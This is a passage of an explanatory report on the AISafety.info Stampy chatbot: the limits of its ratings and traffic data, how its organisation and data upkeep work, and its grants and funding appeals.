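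The sample is also too small for a precise average. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 3.5, which is plausible on a scale this wide, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 6. That calculation also assumes a random sample, but these people chose to respond. MikhailSamin raised the same concern, and noted that the average had fallen after the post reached the EA Forum, whose readers differ from people who arrive through advertisements. The ratings show that some users found the bot helpful or persuasive, but not how many visitors changed their minds or whether the bot does better than Stampy.

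Another LessWrong commenter proposed a better test: asking people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction before and after they used the chatbot. The commenter recalled conversion rates of roughly 30% to 65% when their group tested articles and videos this way. People counted as converted if they added AI to their list or moved it up. The commenter wrote that surveying 300 paid participants would not be "horribly expensive" and would include people who would never have bothered to leave a rating.

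## The record of use, upkeep and funding

Stampy's team has not published a survey of this kind and has said little about how many people use the chatbot. Its traffic figures are for AISafety.info as a whole. In a 2023 forum comment, a team member reported about 20,000 unique visitors a month across the site's different addresses. In the comments on AISafety.info's appeal for funds that year, Steven Kaas, who led the writers and editors, gave a figure of 15,000 for the previous 30 days.

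Both figures may be right, since they probably cover different periods and the first is a total for several addresses. Kaas thought his own number was a poor guide to the longer term. The team had made almost no effort to attract readers yet, and was planning a video for Rob Miles's large YouTube audience.

Neither figure is a count of chatbot users. The chatbot was then a separate prototype. The larger total may include visits to its pages, but the team didn't break it down. Analytics software also usually counts browsers rather than people, and it counts someone who leaves after five seconds the same as someone who reads ten answers. Someone asked how long people stayed on the site, but Kaas's reply gave only the number of visitors. A commenter on *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* (2023), which invited forum readers to look for mistakes in the site's answers, asked for the number of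 daily active users and got no reply.

### What visitors did with the chatbot

*Stampy chatbot usage recordings* is the closest thing to usage data for the chatbot itself. The reviewer watched all the stored recordings from the summer of 2024 that involved the chatbot, but did not give a total. Many visitors scrolled around briefly and left. Some chose a suggested question and seemed to read the answer. Fewer asked a second question, which was almost always another suggestion. The reviewer took this as a sign of "a very casual level of interest". Few outsiders typed in sincere questions of their own.

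Suggested questions led to human-written answers, so many of these visitors probably used the chatbot to browse the FAQ and never saw a generated answer.

The recordings are also weak evidence of how much traffic there was. Their web addresses contain what look like sequential numbers, which rose from 2,012 on 25 June to 3,907 on 14 July, or about 100 a day. These numbers probably include developers' tests and visits to other pages, and the analytics service may have recorded only a sample of visits. They are consistent with a fairly small service, but can't show how many people talked to the chatbot.

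The team could probably produce better figures. StampyAI's *Stampy UI* (2026), a guide to the website's code, lists Matomo, the analytics service that made the recordings, among the site's tools. The site can also count how often readers mark an answer as helpful. The team does not appear to have published analytics or helpfulness counts for the chatbot.

### From a separate prototype to a page on the site

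In April 2023 the chatbot and the FAQ were separate programs. The slides for that month's meeting, *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot*, list them as different projects and give the chatbot two web addresses of its own. The team wanted to combine them. In its 2023 funding application, it aimed to make the chatbot "a major component of the user interface", and the soft-launch post promised the chatbot a more prominent place in a redesign.

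By the summer of 2024, developers were testing a redesigned site with a chat page. The reviewer of the recordings used that page's address to tell the developers' tests from real visits. In October 2025, a team member said the chatbot was on a page of AISafety.info, while the older Stampy address hosted a beta version for testing. By March 2026, the home page had an invitation to ask Stampy.

The move made the chatbot easier to find, but it also made the site's traffic a less reliable measure of the chatbot's use, because anyone who opens the home page now sees the invitation, whether or not they ask anything.

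### Who runs it

AISafety.info is easy to confuse with AISafety.com, a directory of resources for people who work on AI safety or want to. Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a group that maintains websites and directories for the field, runs AISafety.com but not AISafety.info. In its account of its own work, AED lists AISafety.info among the projects it partners with and supports, separately from those it built or maintains, and describes it as a "close partner project" led by Rob Miles.

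AISafety.com also lists projects that need volunteers on its *Volunteer projects* board. Three entries in the version dated 24 March 2026 concern the chatbot. In one, AISafety.info was looking for people to suggest improvements to its articles. The AlignmentSearch entry describes that program as a foundation for the Stampy chatbot and credits Miles's volunteer team with building and maintaining the chatbot. In the third, the Alignment Research Dataset is listed as needing a maintainer.

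AED doesn't necessarily own the projects on this board, which also lists Mikhail Samin's campaign for a moratorium on large AI training runs, a charity evaluator, and many ideas with no owner. A listing shows that someone wanted help and gives a person or group to contact. The status label is weak evidence that a project is running, since the board marks AlignmentSearch as active even though Stampy has replaced it.

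AED and the Stampy team seem to work closely together. The reviewer of the 2024 recordings requested newer ones from someone called Bryce, probably Bryce Robertson, the board's contact for AISafety.com. Both projects also receive grants through Ashgro, which handles money for other projects. But AI Safety Camp also receives grants through Ashgro, and sharing a host for donations doesn't make them one organisation.

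### Whether the documents are up to date

At the launch in December 2023, the team said a process for regularly fetching new articles would keep the chatbot's information current. StampyAI's instructions give one command to save new articles in the database and another to add them to the index that the chatbot searches. If developers run only the first, the chatbot won't find the new articles.

StampyAI also put a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face for others to download. The chatbot does not search this copy, so either the copy or the chatbot's own data can be out of date when the other is not.

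The public copy fell out of date. In April 2025, Hugging Face still listed its last update as 16 November 2023, five weeks before the chatbot's launch announcement. The file history shows that StampyAI had last uploaded the blogs and YouTube transcripts about three months before that update.

In 2026 a contributor to the code confirmed on LessWrong that the Hugging Face copy was out of date. The contributor said they were the main bottleneck and had put off updating it for reasons that now seemed silly. They hoped to return to the work but wouldn't promise to. Another person had used Claude to build a database of nearly 4,000 AI safety papers and wanted to add forum posts and blogs. The contributor recommended the code over the published data to this person, who was already using StampyAI's code as a starting point.

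The evidence about the live chatbot is less clear. In a comment on the launch announcement, one user asked whether it was up to date, because the dataset had not been updated and the bot didn't seem to know some sites on AISafety.com's map of the field. The lack of updates may apply only to the public copy of the dataset. The bot's gaps could be due to how the collection was selected, since many groups on the map may never have been in it.

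Developers kept working on the live index after 2023, switching it to Voyage AI's embeddings, but this didn't require adding new articles. The volunteer board's entry for the dataset describes it as regularly collecting all major sources, but also includes a request for a maintainer. It's hard to be confident that updates are regular when nobody is clearly responsible for them.

A visitor could test whether the index is current by asking the chatbot about several prominent papers from the past few months. One missing paper would prove little, because StampyAI's filters may have excluded it. If all of them were missing but older papers by the same authors came up, the index would probably be old. An index last updated in November 2023 would lack three years of research.

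### Grants and the appeal to keep Stampy alive

By the time it applied for charitable funding on the website Manifund in 2023, AISafety.info had received about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, two grantmakers concerned with existential risk. Both grants funded fellowships that paid editors to write and improve the site's answers. Lightspeed Grants had offered another $75,000 for the same purpose, but had not accepted a larger request to fund a development team.

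Meanwhile, the developers were doing what they could in their free time. In the application, the team said it might hire software developers for the website and chatbot, but only if it raised larger amounts. It also acknowledged that the project might not get enough traction to justify its cost.

The next grants on public record came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of donors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It recommended $60,000 for AISafety.info in 2024. Its 2025 list includes $91,000 for AED but nothing for AISafety.info, and does not show whether the team applied.

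*Keep Stampy Alive*, a funding appeal by Stampy's AI Safety Info, opens with the sentence "Stampy is about to die." The team had cut its usual monthly spending of about $12,000 to $6,000 and was working with a skeleton crew. It asked for $40,000, which it expected to last three to four months, so it evidently planned to return to normal spending.

The appeal is undated, but 2025 is a plausible guess, given the gap in that year's grants. It was online by February 2026, when the donation page of Stampy's AI Safety Info showed $375 from five supporters. By May 2026 the total had reached $395, enough for about two days at the reduced rate.

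The team said that even without more donations it would finish a video with Miles and an improved chatbot "that MIRI is happy with". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. The team doesn't explain MIRI's part in the work in its appeal. MIRI's approval would be good evidence that the chatbot presents MIRI's arguments properly, but weaker evidence that newcomers understand the answers or that the citations are accurate.

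With more money, the team wanted to make the chatbot "actually useful as an epistemic rationality assistant", meaning a program that helps people reason about what is true. The word "actually" suggests the team didn't think it had achieved this yet. A successful appeal would also have funded other plans, including more videos, translations and articles.

Larger donors may have rescued the project, though small donors did not. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list has two entries for AISafety.info, with money from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They total $162,000, enough for about thirteen months at the team's normal rate of spending, plus $26,000 that the fund marks separately. Another entry recommends $150,000 for AISafety.com, as general support for AED.

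These amounts are recommendations, and the team may not have received all of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* warns that some of that year's recommendations might not become grants. The 2026 entries for AISafety.info are also for general support, so the team can decide how much to spend on the chatbot.

The project was still active in 2026. StampyAI updated its guide to the website's code in January. In March, the volunteer board listed AISafety.info as active, and the site's home page still offered the chatbot. The team does not appear to have announced finishing the version it promised in the appeal.
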